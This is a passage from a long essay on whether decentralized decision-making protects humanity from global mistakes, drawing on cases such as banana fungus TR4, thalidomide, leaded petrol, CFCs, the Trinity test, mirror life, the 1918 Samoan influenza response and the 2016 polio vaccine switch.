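In December 2025, laboratory tests confirmed the banana fungus Tropical race 4 (TR4) in Ecuador, the world's largest banana exporter. The outbreak was on a 7-hectare farm in the southern province of El Oro, and the government declared it contained (EPPO, *Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense Tropical race 4 is officially confirmed*, 2026). In July 2026, the authorities confirmed a second case in the same province (Espinoza Gutiérrez, *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates massive nationwide contingency plan*, 2026). That month, growers asked for stronger precautions before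 the El Niño weather pattern arrived (ABC Color, *Bananeros de Ecuador piden reforzar medidas contra plaga Fusarium*, 2026). El Niño often floods Ecuador's coast, and floodwater can carry infected soil from one farm to another.

The fungus is also still spreading in Asia. EPPO's *First report of Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense Tropical race 4* (2026) adds Bangladesh to the list of affected countries and describes symptoms on local bananas as well as Cavendish. Tobing's *Fusarium Wilt* (2026) describes damage across Indonesia.

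The banana fungus is easier to contain than the maize and potato blights were, because it lives in soil and moves slowly unless people, tools or water carry it. Most bananas are also not Cavendish. Polora's *Why do supermarket bananas all taste the same?* (2026) cites an older estimate from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) that Cavendish accounted for about 43% of world production, and that countries traded only about 11% of the harvest. But replacing Cavendish will take much longer than replacing Texas cytoplasm did. Cavendish is sterile, so breeders cannot simply cross it with a resistant plant. The fruit company Chiquita announced a breedable Cavendish in November 2026, which could remove that obstacle. Breeders would still need to produce a resistant banana that people want to buy, and growers would have to replant their farms.

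### Diets and seed banks

Whether crops are becoming more uniform depends on the region and on how we measure diversity. Hybrids made from the six most popular inbred lines covered 71% of American maize land in 1969 but 43% in 1980. Yet when Stephen Smith compared the proteins of commercial hybrids from 1981 and 1986, he found no increase in diversity. American wheat growers also had more varieties to choose from, although researchers traced 400 of them to just 74 ancestors. Meanwhile, in many developing countries, a few high-yielding wheats were replacing many local ones. By 1984 one of them, Sonalika, covered 67% of the wheat land in Bangladesh.

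National diets have become more alike as well. In 2014 Colin Khoury and colleagues reported that the food supplies of 152 countries had become 36% more similar on average between 1961 and 2009. Over the same period, the typical country's food supply came to include more crops. A country could therefore become less dependent on one staple while sharing more of its risks with the rest of the world.

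The latest global assessment is FAO's *The Third Report on the State of the World’s Plant Genetic Resources* (2025). People cultivate about 6,000 plant species, but nine crops provide 60% of production, according to Chronicle India's summary, *State of the World’s Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (SoW3)*. On average, about 6% of the diversity in farmers' traditional varieties is under threat, and in nine regions the figure is 18% or more. Although these figures are worrying, growing nine separate crops still does a good deal to contain disease, because a disease that kills wheat usually cannot infect potatoes or soybeans. It offers less protection against a drought or fertilizer shortage that affects several crops at once.

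According to Rural 21's *State of the World's Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture*, the FAO assessment also shows that more seed is now in storage. Seed banks hold nearly six million samples, many of them varieties that farmers no longer grow. Because the banks preserve these alternatives deliberately, their survival no longer depends on some farmers being too poor or too slow to adopt the popular variety. Many seed banks also keep copies elsewhere. When war cut researchers off from a major collection near Aleppo in Syria, they withdrew duplicate seeds from the Svalbard vault in Norway in 2015 and grew new stocks.

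However, a seed bank cannot replant a country by itself. It usually keeps only a small amount of each variety, and breeders may need years to move a useful gene into a crop that farmers will accept. Breeders also complain that many samples come with too little information about how the plants perform. The rapid recovery from the corn blight depended instead on the stocks and breeding lines that seed companies already had. The National Research Council warns that many developing countries have no comparable seed industry, so the same mistake could last much longer there.

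### The case for uniform crops

The American Phytopathological Society's timeline lists both the corn blight and Norman Borlaug's Nobel Peace Prize under 1970. Borlaug had bred high-yielding wheat and helped introduce it in Mexico, India and Pakistan, where it prevented a great deal of hunger. Maize improved too, and world production rose by 84% between the early 1960s and the mid-1980s. Better varieties account for about half the increase in American yields of major crops over several decades.

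These gains could easily outweigh an occasional epidemic. Suppose a uniform crop yields 20% more than a mixture of older varieties but loses 15% of its harvest to disease once every twenty years. The epidemics reduce its average yield by less than 1%, and even in an epidemic year it produces slightly more than the mixture. People who refused the new varieties on principle would often have gone hungry for no benefit.

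A high average yield matters less to people who cannot survive one bad year, as the Irish famine showed. High yields also do not require every kind of uniformity. Texas cytoplasm, for example, saved labour in seed production but did not cause the hybrids' high yields, so companies could have kept normal cytoplasm in part of the crop without lowering yields. Farmers can also plant several modern varieties in the same field. The National Research Council cites trials in which such mixtures yielded at least as much as their components, and mixtures can slow the spread of disease. The main obstacle is often that mills and other processors want a uniform crop.

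## Technologies that spread worldwide

Farmers who planted maize with normal cytoplasm in 1970 kept most of their crop while their neighbours lost theirs. Refusing a harmful technology does not always protect people so well, because some technologies cause harm even in places where nobody used them. The table compares four products that companies sold worldwide in the twentieth century.

| Product | How far it spread | When people learned of the harm | What ended it | Did refusing protect a country? |
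| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thalidomide | 46 countries, 1957–1962 | 1961 | Companies withdrew it and governments banned it | Almost completely |
| Leaded petrol | Nearly every country, 1923–2021 | Warnings from 1924, large surveys in the 1970s | One national ban after another | It would have, but few refused |
| Chlorofluorocarbons | Worldwide from the 1930s | Theory in 1974, ozone hole in 1985 | A treaty that every country joined | No |
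| Fossil fuels | Worldwide | Theory in 1896, clear measurements by the 1990s | Still in use | Hardly at all |

### Thalidomide

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it could stop a fetus's arms and legs from growing. Companies sold it in 46 countries, according to *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports more than 10,000 babies with birth defects.

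In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide. By law, a new drug could then go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had joined the agency the month before. Kelsey could have just signed it off, as BBVA OpenMind points out, but she ruled that it was incomplete, partly because Merrell had not looked at long-term safety. This restarted the 60 days (Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes her objections). Merrell's staff visited her office and phoned constantly, but WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) recounts that she kept asking for more data every 60 days.

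In February 1961, before she knew about the birth defects, Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor who had seen nerve damage in patients taking thalidomide for long periods. She then asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Thalidomide had been on sale since 1958 in Britain, where new drugs did not yet need official safety approval, so its use there had already produced evidence that American patients could not provide. The comparison mechanism worked here because the United States was slower to allow the drug and Kelsey was reading British journals.

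The paediatrician Widukind Lenz traced the birth defects to thalidomide by visiting affected families in West Germany. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* describes how parents mentioned the drug on two consecutive days in November 1961. Grünenthal withdrew it that month, and Merrell dropped its American application four months later. Lenz found the cause fairly quickly because the defects were so unusual and appeared within months of the dose. If thalidomide had slightly raised the rate of a common illness in middle age, it might have stayed on sale for decades. Even with such clear evidence, Canadian pharmacies kept selling the drug until March 1962, and Japanese companies did not recall it until that September.

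Thalidomide still harmed some Americans. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that doctors received millions of pills for supposed clinical trials. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* gives an estimate of 17 affected births, some to mothers who had obtained the drug abroad. The true number could be higher, since Merrell told doctors they "need not bother much about keeping records".

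Canada's experience gives a rough idea of the harm thalidomide would have done if the United States had approved it. Merrell's version was available by prescription in Canada for about a year, and more than 100 Canadian babies were born with defects. The United States had ten times as many people, so the same rate would have meant more than a thousand.

Much of this probably depended on Kelsey. Colleagues at the FDA shared her doubts about Merrell's data, and the law let her delay approval. But the law also made approval the default, Merrell's representative was on friendly terms with other FDA staff, and Canadian officials had accepted the drug. A less stubborn reviewer could easily have approved it. Humanity as a whole was better protected, because its protection did not depend on any particular country making the right decision. East Germany, for instance, also refused the drug, and its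 experts decided without Kelsey's help.

### Leaded petrol

A country that refused leaded petrol would also have protected most of its own children, because exposure was greatest near busy roads and in cities, even though some of the lead travelled as far as the Greenland ice sheet. Unlike with thalidomide, hardly any government refused for long.

Leaded petrol spread worldwide despite early warnings. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that was making the lead additive, and New York City banned the fuel until 1928. At a government conference in 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. An official committee then examined about 250 drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds for a ban but urged the government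 to keep studying the question.

The government largely left research on the safety of leaded gasoline to industry. For the next four decades, much of it came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory relied on money from the companies that made and sold the lead additive. Kehoe held that lead was natural in the body and harmless below a certain level. Governments that seemed to have reached the same conclusion independently were therefore often relying on the same few studies, so their errors were correlated.

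Japan and the United States were the first large countries to turn away from leaded petrol, partly because in the 1970s they wanted cars to have catalytic converters, which clean other pollutants from exhaust but are ruined by lead. Other countries followed at very different times. *The Fuels Campaign*, from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), says that 117 countries were still using leaded petrol in 2002. Most of Africa had stopped by 2006 and most of the Asia-Pacific region by 2007, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*.

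This staggered phase-out helped researchers measure the harm. Between 1976 and 1980, as American refiners used less lead, the average amount in Americans' blood fell by 37%. One country's decline could have had another cause, such as less lead in paint or food cans, but a 1999 review found that blood lead had fallen along with petrol lead in many countries that had acted in different years. If every government had banned leaded petrol in the same year, other explanations would have been much harder to rule out.

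But the comparison came very late, and many governments were slow to use it. The American blood results appeared in 1983, almost two decades before UNEP counted those 117 countries. Some companies also worked to keep their remaining customers. In 2010 Innospec, which made the additive, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to continue buying it.

A study for UNEP estimated that ending leaded petrol prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year, a figure that DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) repeats. The estimate is rough because most countries have poor data on lead exposure. Even if the true number is much smaller, leaded petrol was far more harmful than thalidomide, which did its damage quickly and visibly enough for people to stop using it.

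### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Refrigerator manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1930s because earlier coolants could poison people or catch fire, while CFCs were non-toxic and barely reacted with anything. That stability turned out to be a flaw, because it lets CFCs last long enough in the lower atmosphere to drift up into the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

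Ultraviolet light up there breaks CFCs apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), and then loses it again when it meets a free oxygen atom (O):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine comes out of its reactions with ozone unchanged, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone loss is much faster over Antarctica. In winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps extremely cold air there, and clouds form in it. Reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that destroy ozone as soon as sunlight returns in spring.

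Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans within several years, but other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its earlier peak. Because CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere within a few years, the countries that had acted were no better protected than the rest, and the worst damage appeared over Antarctica, which has no industry.

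Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole in 1985. It was far deeper than anyone had predicted, because earlier models left out the reactions on cloud particles. American satellites had recorded it too, but their data system had flagged the very low readings as possible errors. Independence helped here by letting a British group with its own instruments notice what the American group had not yet recognized, rather than by letting anyone refuse a product.

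Paul Crutzen, who shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, thought humanity had been extremely lucky that industry developed CFCs instead of bromine compounds. Atom for atom, bromine destroys roughly 60 times as much ozone as the chlorine in CFCs, and it does not need polar clouds to do so. In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), Crutzen concluded that bromine compounds could have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

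Bromine is scarcer and more expensive than chlorine, so the choice of chlorine was not pure chance. But nobody chose it to protect the ozone layer, which nobody knew was at risk. Crutzen's example is a serious problem for the decentralization hypothesis. Dozens of governments and firms adopted CFCs after sensible safety checks, and they would probably have adopted a bromine compound that passed the same checks. If so, the number of decision-makers would have made no difference.

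### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, two years after scientists discovered the ozone hole. It limits how much of each chemical a country produces and consumes, rather than how much escapes into the air (Ozone Secretariat, *Kigali Amendment*, 2026). Production was easier to check than emissions because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs.

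The first version of the Montreal Protocol only required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments later tightened it to a full phase-out by 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for developing ones, and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for the change. Members also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a government that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. This made free riding much less attractive.

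The incentives to cut CFCs were unusually good. American government figures from the late 1980s implied that doing so would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country did the same. Chemical companies could also expect to sell the substitutes. Because the largest users had strong reasons to act anyway, success on this commons problem is weak evidence that countries can solve harder ones.

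The 198 parties to the Montreal Protocol have together phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world that had never controlled these substances, and found that it would lose two-thirds of its ozone by 2065.

The Montreal Protocol still depends on monitoring to detect violations. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there cracked down. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties agreed on US$695 million for the treaty's fund for 2027 to 2029 but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions with too few.

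The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The official 2022 assessment projected that it would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies remain in place. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), which co-sponsors the assessments, reports these dates in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

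The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to recovery because it depends so much on the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since the early 1990s (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex and says it would have been larger without the fall in ozone-depleting chemicals. A more lasting concern is leakage from factories that use these chemicals as raw materials, which the treaty allows. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 3.6% of the amount produced for this purpose escapes, rather than the 0.5% in their reference case. If leakage continues at that rate, recovery outside the polar regions could come about seven years later.

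The 86 years from 1980 to 2066 are about the length of a long human life, so CFCs were barely a bounded mistake. They stayed bounded because nearly every government acted together.

### Fossil carbon

Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere as CFCs do, so a country that stops burning coal, oil and gas still warms with the rest of the world. Its restraint reduces that warming somewhat, since warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, but everyone shares the benefit. A country responsible for 1% of emissions would prevent about 1% of future warming by stopping completely, and less if its restraint lowered the price of fuel and other countries burned more.

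Past restraint in emissions reduced warming, though hardly any of that restraint was deliberate. The United States, with around a twentieth of the world's people, has produced about a quarter of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. If everyone had emitted at the American rate, the total would be several times larger, and so would the warming. Most people emitted little because they were poor, and they emit more as they grow richer.

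People could reverse some of the damage from climate change but not all of it, according to the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), finished in 2023. Average surface temperature would stop rising soon after net carbon dioxide emissions reached zero, and would fall if people removed more of the gas than they emitted. Arctic sea ice would grow back in a cooler climate. But glaciers will go on melting for decades or centuries, and carbon released from thawing permafrost will not return for centuries. The deep ocean will stay warmer and more acidic for centuries to millennia, and extinct species will not come back.

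Sea-level rise is the clearest example of an effect that continues long after the decision that caused it. The IPCC expects the sea to rise by 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming peaks at 1.5 °C, and by 4 to 10 metres if it peaks at 3 °C. A rise of several metres would submerge many of today's coastal cities, but people would have a long time to move. So fossil fuels have already caused irreversible losses, but these are not an irreversible mistake for civilization as a whole unless warming proves much more destructive than the IPCC's central projections.

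Joint action on climate change has been weaker than it was on CFCs. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the 2026 UN climate talks in Turkey, puts expected warming at about 2.6 °C if countries fully carry out their national plans, compared with more than 4 °C in some projections from before the 2015 Paris Agreement. That is progress, at least on paper, but Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the talks ended without agreement on a proposed "pact". Nearly every part of the economy relies on fossil fuels, and many governments depend on selling them, whereas CFCs were a small industry with substitutes on the way.

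Separate national decisions have helped in one important respect, by making solar power cheaper. Germany began paying generous prices for solar power in 2000, when it was still very expensive, and Chinese manufacturers later produced panels in enormous quantities. The price of panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s. Developing a cheap alternative is a best-shot problem, in which a few countries' efforts can make it available to everyone. A world government that considered solar power a waste of money in 2000 could have prevented this development.

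### The Trinity test

With CFCs and fossil fuels, the harm built up over decades as millions of people used them. With a few other technologies, a single act might endanger everyone. In July 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so in principle the reaction could heat the surrounding air enough to keep going and spread through the whole atmosphere.

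Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think it practically impossible for the bomb to ignite the atmosphere. The main one was that hot air radiates energy away. A fire can spread only if it produces heat faster than it loses it, and the physicists calculated that burning nitrogen would always lose heat faster. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report. Even with assumptions chosen to favour ignition, such as a very high rate of fusion, they found that losses exceeded gains by a factor of at least about 1.6. That minimum occurred at temperatures far higher than the bomb could produce across a large region of air.

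The United States tested the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Calculations had correctly predicted that it would not ignite the atmosphere, and later physics has strengthened that conclusion. The test matters for the decentralization hypothesis because a few scientists and officials accepted the remaining risk for everybody, in secret, without asking any other government or even most of their own. Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the project, later recalled that they would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, although Hans Bethe disputed that anyone had used such a figure.

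The real risk included the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. Suppose a calculation rules out disaster, but one in a thousand such calculations has a serious flaw, and disaster follows in one in a hundred of the flawed cases. The chance of disaster is then 1 in 100,000, over three times Compton's limit, however small the calculated risk. Excellent physicists did get an important reaction wrong when they misjudged the yield of the Castle Bravo test in 1954. More reviewers would have helped, but because of secrecy, most of those available worked on the same project and relied on the same measurements.

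Having more governments would not have reduced the danger of a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere. German physicists were also working on nuclear energy, and Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later wrote that Werner Heisenberg had given him no definite answer about whether a chain reaction could be controlled. Fear of a German bomb was also the main reason the American project started in such a hurry. If ignition had been possible, rivalry would have given several states a reason to take the risk, and the most confident or desperate of them would have made the decision for everyone else.

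### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms, but nobody has made one. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could pose an unprecedented danger to people, animals and plants, and asked researchers not to create them. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how scientists in other countries then took up the question.

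The appeal was unusual because some of the signatories had worked towards mirror life or related goals. They gave up a research aim before it was feasible, whereas Henderson and Farman were warning about products already on the market. Researchers, funders and ethicists continued the discussion at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. By then there was broad agreement on the central point. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) opens with the synthetic biologist John Glass saying that "pretty much everyone" thought creating mirror life was a very bad idea.

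The dispute is now mostly about where the limits should be. Mirror-image molecules are not alive and could lead to better medicines, so banning all research with them would sacrifice benefits unrelated to mirror organisms. But a ban on only the final organism might take effect too late, when many laboratories were already close to making one. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, Cara (2026) reports that some scientists want a ban or at least heavy restrictions. Ireland finds that preventing mirror life is proving harder than the wide agreement suggests.

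In *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, Tucholski (2026) argues that regulators often decide what to review based on the organism or genetic sequence a project uses. Artificial cells can fall outside these categories. Tucholski recommends considering what a system can do and where people intend to use it, and also draws attention to when in a project the review happens. Timing is especially important for anything that can't be recalled after release.

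Broad agreement also protects less than it seems to, because of the unilateralist's curse. If twenty laboratories eventually have the ability to create mirror bacteria, and each has only a 1% chance per year of doing so, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is 87%. A promise by nineteen of them would leave the twentieth free to act, so prevention would also require restraint from funders, suppliers and governments in every country with the necessary skills.

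Biologists have more time to assess the risks of mirror life than physicists had before the Trinity test. Glickstein and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* for the research organization RAND, think scientists might be able to develop mirror life in the next ten to thirty years. The physicists of 1942 had three years, during a war, and were not free to consult outsiders. Biologists can debate in public and let other groups check the warning, and governments can still agree on rules before anyone has a nearly finished organism to defend.

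## Epidemics and worldwide vaccination policy

Nobody has yet made a mirror organism, but natural germs cross borders whatever governments want. Governments can still decide, separately or together, whether to close a port or a school, or change a vaccine. Epidemics therefore provide cases of both separate and joint decisions, including one in which nearly the whole world deliberately made the same change at once.

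### The two Samoas in 1918

In 1918 the United States Navy governed American Samoa, and New Zealand governed Western Samoa, which it had taken from Germany in 1914. The two colonies were about 50 km apart, and *Paradise Locked* (McLane, 2013) describes how Samoans often sailed and married across the border. When the influenza pandemic approached late that year, the two administrations responded in opposite ways.

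The steamship *Talune* left Auckland on 30 October 1918 with sick crew members and reached Apia, the main port of Western Samoa, on 7 November. Nobody in New Zealand had sent a warning by wireless, and the captain told people who were ill to hide it, according to McLane's *A blunder which amounts to a crime*. The port's health officer let the ship in, and the governor, Robert Logan, kept the port open. By the end of the year, officials had counted 7,542 deaths among 30,738 people, or about 25%. DigitalNZ's *The 1918 Influenza Pandemic in Samoa and the Wider Pacific* gives a lower figure of 22%, and *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* gives 19% to 22%.

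Nobody in American Samoa died of the pandemic. Its governor, John Poyer, read about the disease in newspapers and radio bulletins and imposed a quarantine at the end of October without orders from Washington. A mail ship from San Francisco arrived on 3 November after 14 people on board had fallen ill. Poyer's staff isolated those who were still sick, and nobody on the islands caught the disease from them. He later closed the colony to all ships from Western Samoa. Local chiefs organized boat patrols, because a single unnoticed landing could have brought in the virus. At Western Samoa's death rate, between 1,500 and 2,000 of American Samoa's 8,000 people would have died.

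The harm stayed on one side of the border because someone closed it in time. If one governor had run both colonies, they would probably have had the same outcome, good or bad.

However, the two governors faced different choices. About three times as many foreign ships visited Apia, and the planters and shipping agents there would have opposed a quarantine. German rule had weakened the chiefs in Western Samoa, so Logan had fewer people who could enforce one. Poyer had almost unlimited power, few traders to offend and an earlier warning. McLane thinks these differences between the administrations decided the outcome, but adds that American Samoa could have suffered the same disaster with a bit of bad luck.

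American Samoa could also have helped its neighbour recover, but people who escape a disaster can help only if the authorities in the stricken area let them. American Samoa's three doctors and nearly thirty trained assistants offered to go to Western Samoa. Logan's administration never accepted, and Logan broke off radio contact after a dispute over quarantined mail.

Elsewhere, most quarantines against ships failed in 1918. *Back to the Future* explains that some governments acted after the virus had arrived, and that infected travellers without symptoms got past other quarantines. Australia's quarantine kept out the deadly second wave until December. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* identifies only one area in the South Pacific with no reported arrival of the virus by 1922, the remote Lau and Yasawa islands of Fiji. But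 even a temporary quarantine seems to have reduced the harm in several Pacific territories.

In 2020 several Pacific governments stopped nearly all passenger flights and prevented COVID-19 from spreading widely until 2022, when most of their adults had received a vaccine. Epidemiologists had been too pessimistic in considering timely quarantine unrealistic for most Pacific territories, almost all of which had commercial air service by 2009. Governments can still create the isolation that slow ships once provided if they are willing to pay for it.

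### How governments copied COVID-19 restrictions

Most governments responded to COVID-19 much more similarly than the two Samoan administrations had responded to influenza. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examined five measures in the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies: closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, restricting movement within the country and running information campaigns. Four of the five each reached about 80% of these countries within two weeks in March 2020, although the countries differed widely in their hospitals, age structures and how far the virus had spread.

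In a model of how quickly each of 36 countries adopted each measure, every earlier adoption by another country in the same region raised a country's adoption rate by about 32%. A country's own death rate from COVID-19 poorly predicted when it acted. More democratic countries acted more slowly but were more sensitive to what their neighbours did.

This is good evidence of copying, but neighbouring countries also tend to catch a virus at about the same time, which could make independent decisions look like imitation. *How does globalization affect COVID-19 responses?*, a study of travel restrictions, partly addresses this problem by accounting for recent infections in neighbouring countries. Neighbours' restrictions still predicted a country's own. Shared fear surely also explains some of the common timing. Either way, any errors these governments made were likely to be correlated.

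*Decision-Making in the Dark* (Curini, Daniele and Stanig, 2025) tracks daily COVID-19 policy in OECD countries from January 2020 to March 2022. Governments tended to tighten their rules in the days after their neighbours did, but the study found no discernible effect when neighbours relaxed theirs. Some restrictions may therefore have lasted too long.

Curini gives more detail in *Policy emulation and government intervention*, an opinionated article for the free-market think tank IREF. A typical increase in the strictness of neighbours' rules affected a country's policy about twice as much as a typical increase in its own deaths. Governments also copied the nearest countries rather than the most successful ones, which is a serious problem for the comparison mechanism. Curini suggests that some experts and officials had gained influence from the emergency, that people exaggerated the danger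 of reopening, and that leaders disliked reversing themselves. These explanations are plausible, but there is also a more innocent one. A neighbour's closure may warn a government of a danger it has missed, while a neighbour's reopening may mean only that the neighbour's outbreak has passed.

Copying can be sensible when time is short, even though experiments on group learning suggest that it sacrifices variety for speed. If infections double every three days, a government that waits two weeks for better evidence will face about 25 times as many. In March 2020, Italy's overwhelmed hospitals showed what could happen elsewhere. A school can reopen if closing it proves unnecessary, so copying a closure for a few weeks was a reasonable gamble. The argument weakens after several months, as evidence accumulates and children fall further behind.

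Policies still varied enough between countries for people to learn from the differences. Sweden kept schools open for younger children in spring 2020 and never ordered a general lockdown. It had many more COVID-19 deaths that year than Norway or Finland, but its excess deaths from 2020 to 2022 were among the lowest in Europe. This suggested that schools could often stay open with less risk than many governments had feared, though it may have helped that many Swedes live alone and can work from home.

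*Managing Pandemics* (2023) used differences between countries to estimate that lockdowns prevented about 3.6 million deaths in richer countries over the first 100 days. Timely partial lockdowns worked better than stricter ones, and measures within a country worked better than border closures. In developing countries lockdowns were ineffective, perhaps because people could not afford to stay home. Relaxing restrictions from mid-May 2020 did not lead to a strong resurgence, except when governments reopened borders.

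The estimate of lives saved is uncertain, because many people would have stayed home without an order and governments did not choose their policies at random. The result about borders is compatible with American Samoa's success, since most developed countries closed their borders only after the virus had arrived. Researchers could compare these measures only because governments adopted different ones at different times.

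### Several kinds of COVID-19 vaccine

Vaccine developers' approaches varied more than governments' restrictions did. Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna used messenger RNA, which gives cells instructions for making a viral protein. Oxford–AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson delivered the gene for that protein inside a harmless virus. Sinovac and Sinopharm used killed coronavirus, while Novavax used the protein itself.

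This variety protected against several failures. The University of Queensland abandoned its vaccine in December 2020 because it caused false positives on some HIV tests. Australia had ordered 51 million doses and bought more of other vaccines instead. Merck dropped two candidates in January 2021, and a messenger RNA vaccine from CureVac was only about 48% effective. When regulators linked AstraZeneca's vaccine to rare blood clots in 2021, many European governments could offer younger people a different one.

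A single good COVID-19 vaccine could in principle protect everyone, so separate attempts to develop one were especially valuable. But the designs were not completely independent, because most of the leading vaccines relied on the same spike protein from the original virus. When the Omicron variant arrived in late 2021 with many changes to that protein, the vaccines all became much worse at preventing infection, although they still gave considerable protection against severe disease. Vaccines also reached poor countries late, because rich countries had bought most of the early doses.

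### Why polio planners wanted everyone to switch together

In April 2016, governments almost everywhere changed their polio vaccines in the same way at the same time. This was probably the largest deliberate synchronized experiment in public health history, and its planners had a good reason to synchronize it.

Poliovirus has three types, and immunity to one does little to protect against the others. Most poorer countries used an oral vaccine containing live but weakened viruses of all three types. It was cheap and easy to give. The weakened viruses multiply in the gut, where they produce immunity that helps stop a child from passing polio on. Campaigns with this vaccine helped reduce paralytic polio by more than 99.9% after the Global Polio Eradication Initiative began in 1988.

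The disadvantage of a live vaccine is that the virus can evolve. In one or two of every million people vaccinated, the virus regains enough strength to cause paralysis. It can also spread from child to child in a poorly vaccinated community until it becomes as dangerous as wild polio. Blake, Pons-Salort and colleagues (2018) estimate in *Type 2 poliovirus detection after global withdrawal of trivalent oral vaccine* that such spread starts about one outbreak for every 500 million people vaccinated.

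Type 2 was the obvious part of the polio vaccine to remove. The last natural case of wild type 2 polio was in 1999, and an international commission certified its eradication in September 2015. The main remaining reason to vaccinate against type 2 was to protect children from viruses derived from the vaccine itself. *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015) reported that type 2 had caused more than 97% of the 686 paralysis cases linked to vaccine-derived outbreaks since 2006. Health officials therefore planned to replace the old vaccine with one containing only types 1 and 3.

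Timing was the difficult part. Once a country stopped using type 2 vaccine, babies born there would grow up with little or no gut immunity to type 2. If a neighbouring country kept using the old vaccine, live type 2 virus could cross the border and spread among those children, and their number would grow as long as the neighbour waited. This was a weakest-link problem, because one late country could endanger all the others. It is also the best argument for synchronization among the cases considered so far.

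Governments agreed to the plan in May 2015 at the World Health Assembly, where they set policy for the World Health Organization (WHO), and no world authority imposed it on them. Each government would choose a day between 17 April and 1 May 2016 to stop using the old vaccine nationwide, and would destroy whatever was left. Planners chose April partly because polio spreads least in the tropics at that time of year.

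Before the switch, countries used about two billion doses of the trivalent vaccine a year. *Implementing the Synchronized Global Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Polio Vaccines* (Ramirez Gonzalez, Farrell and colleagues, 2017) reports that 98% of the 155 countries and territories had stopped using the trivalent vaccine by 1 May, and all of them by 12 May.

As a precaution, planners also said they would postpone the switch until at least April 2017 if a type 2 outbreak persisted during the six months before September 2015. They stockpiled live type 2 vaccine to fight any later outbreaks. Countries using only the oral vaccine also had to introduce at least one dose of an injected vaccine, which contains killed viruses of all three types. Killed virus cannot start an outbreak, and the injection protects well against paralysis, but it is much less effective at stopping infection in the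 gut. In Israel, where almost every child had received the injection, wild type 1 polio spread without causing any obvious illness, and officials tracked the virus by testing sewage.

### From success to failure

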